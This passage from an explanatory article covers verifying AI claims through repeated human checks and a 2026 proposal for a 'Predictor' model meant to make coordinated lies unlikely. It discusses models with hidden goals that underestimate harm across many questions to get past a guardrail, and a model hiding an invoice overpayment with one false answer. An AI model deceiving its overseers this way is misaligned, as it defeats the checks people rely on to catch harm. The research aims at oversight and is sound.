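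Human error also limits how many checks are useful, because a mistake can make a true claim fail. Suppose δ is 5%, c is 95%, the organiser makes only reference checks and an honest model always answers adequately. If each check catches a false claim half the time, she needs five rounds and accepts a true claim with probability at least 77%. If the schedule has 100 requirements and may break just one, she needs 314 rounds, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to about one in ten million.

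Several easy checks can be more reliable than one difficult exact check, when each easy check has a good chance of catching an error. The paper compares two ways to check the product of two matrices. Multiplying them again is exact, but if a person gets this right only 93.8% of the time, a wrong product could be accepted 6.2% of the time. Rūsiņš Freivalds' test multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones, and catches a wrong product at least half of the time. Five rounds lower the chance of accepting a wrong product from 6.2% to 3.3%, and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time.

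These human error rates are assumptions. In the paper's simulations, a second language model took the person's place. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for only some pairs of models.

### Making coordinated lies unlikely

No existing record can show whether a proposed action will cause harm next year. For such questions, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a model that makes coordinated lies unlikely to develop. The model, called the Predictor, gives probabilities for statements about the world. In its training data, most texts count only as evidence that someone made a claim, and only such things as direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.

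A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. A dangerous Predictor would therefore have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the models that training could produce would do this, and that nothing in the training favours them.

For example, suppose a disaster required 40 particular estimates all to be too low. If each independently had an even chance of being too low, all 40 would be too low in about one model in a trillion. But a model with a hidden goal could make them all too low, so the argument depends on training not giving the Predictor such a goal.

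The paper proves an upper bound on the chance of training a dangerous Predictor, but the proof assumes that dangerous models are rare and that training works as intended. The paper also describes what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished method. The result covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, and excludes harm from honest mistakes. In the invoice example, the model could hide an overpayment with a single false answer.
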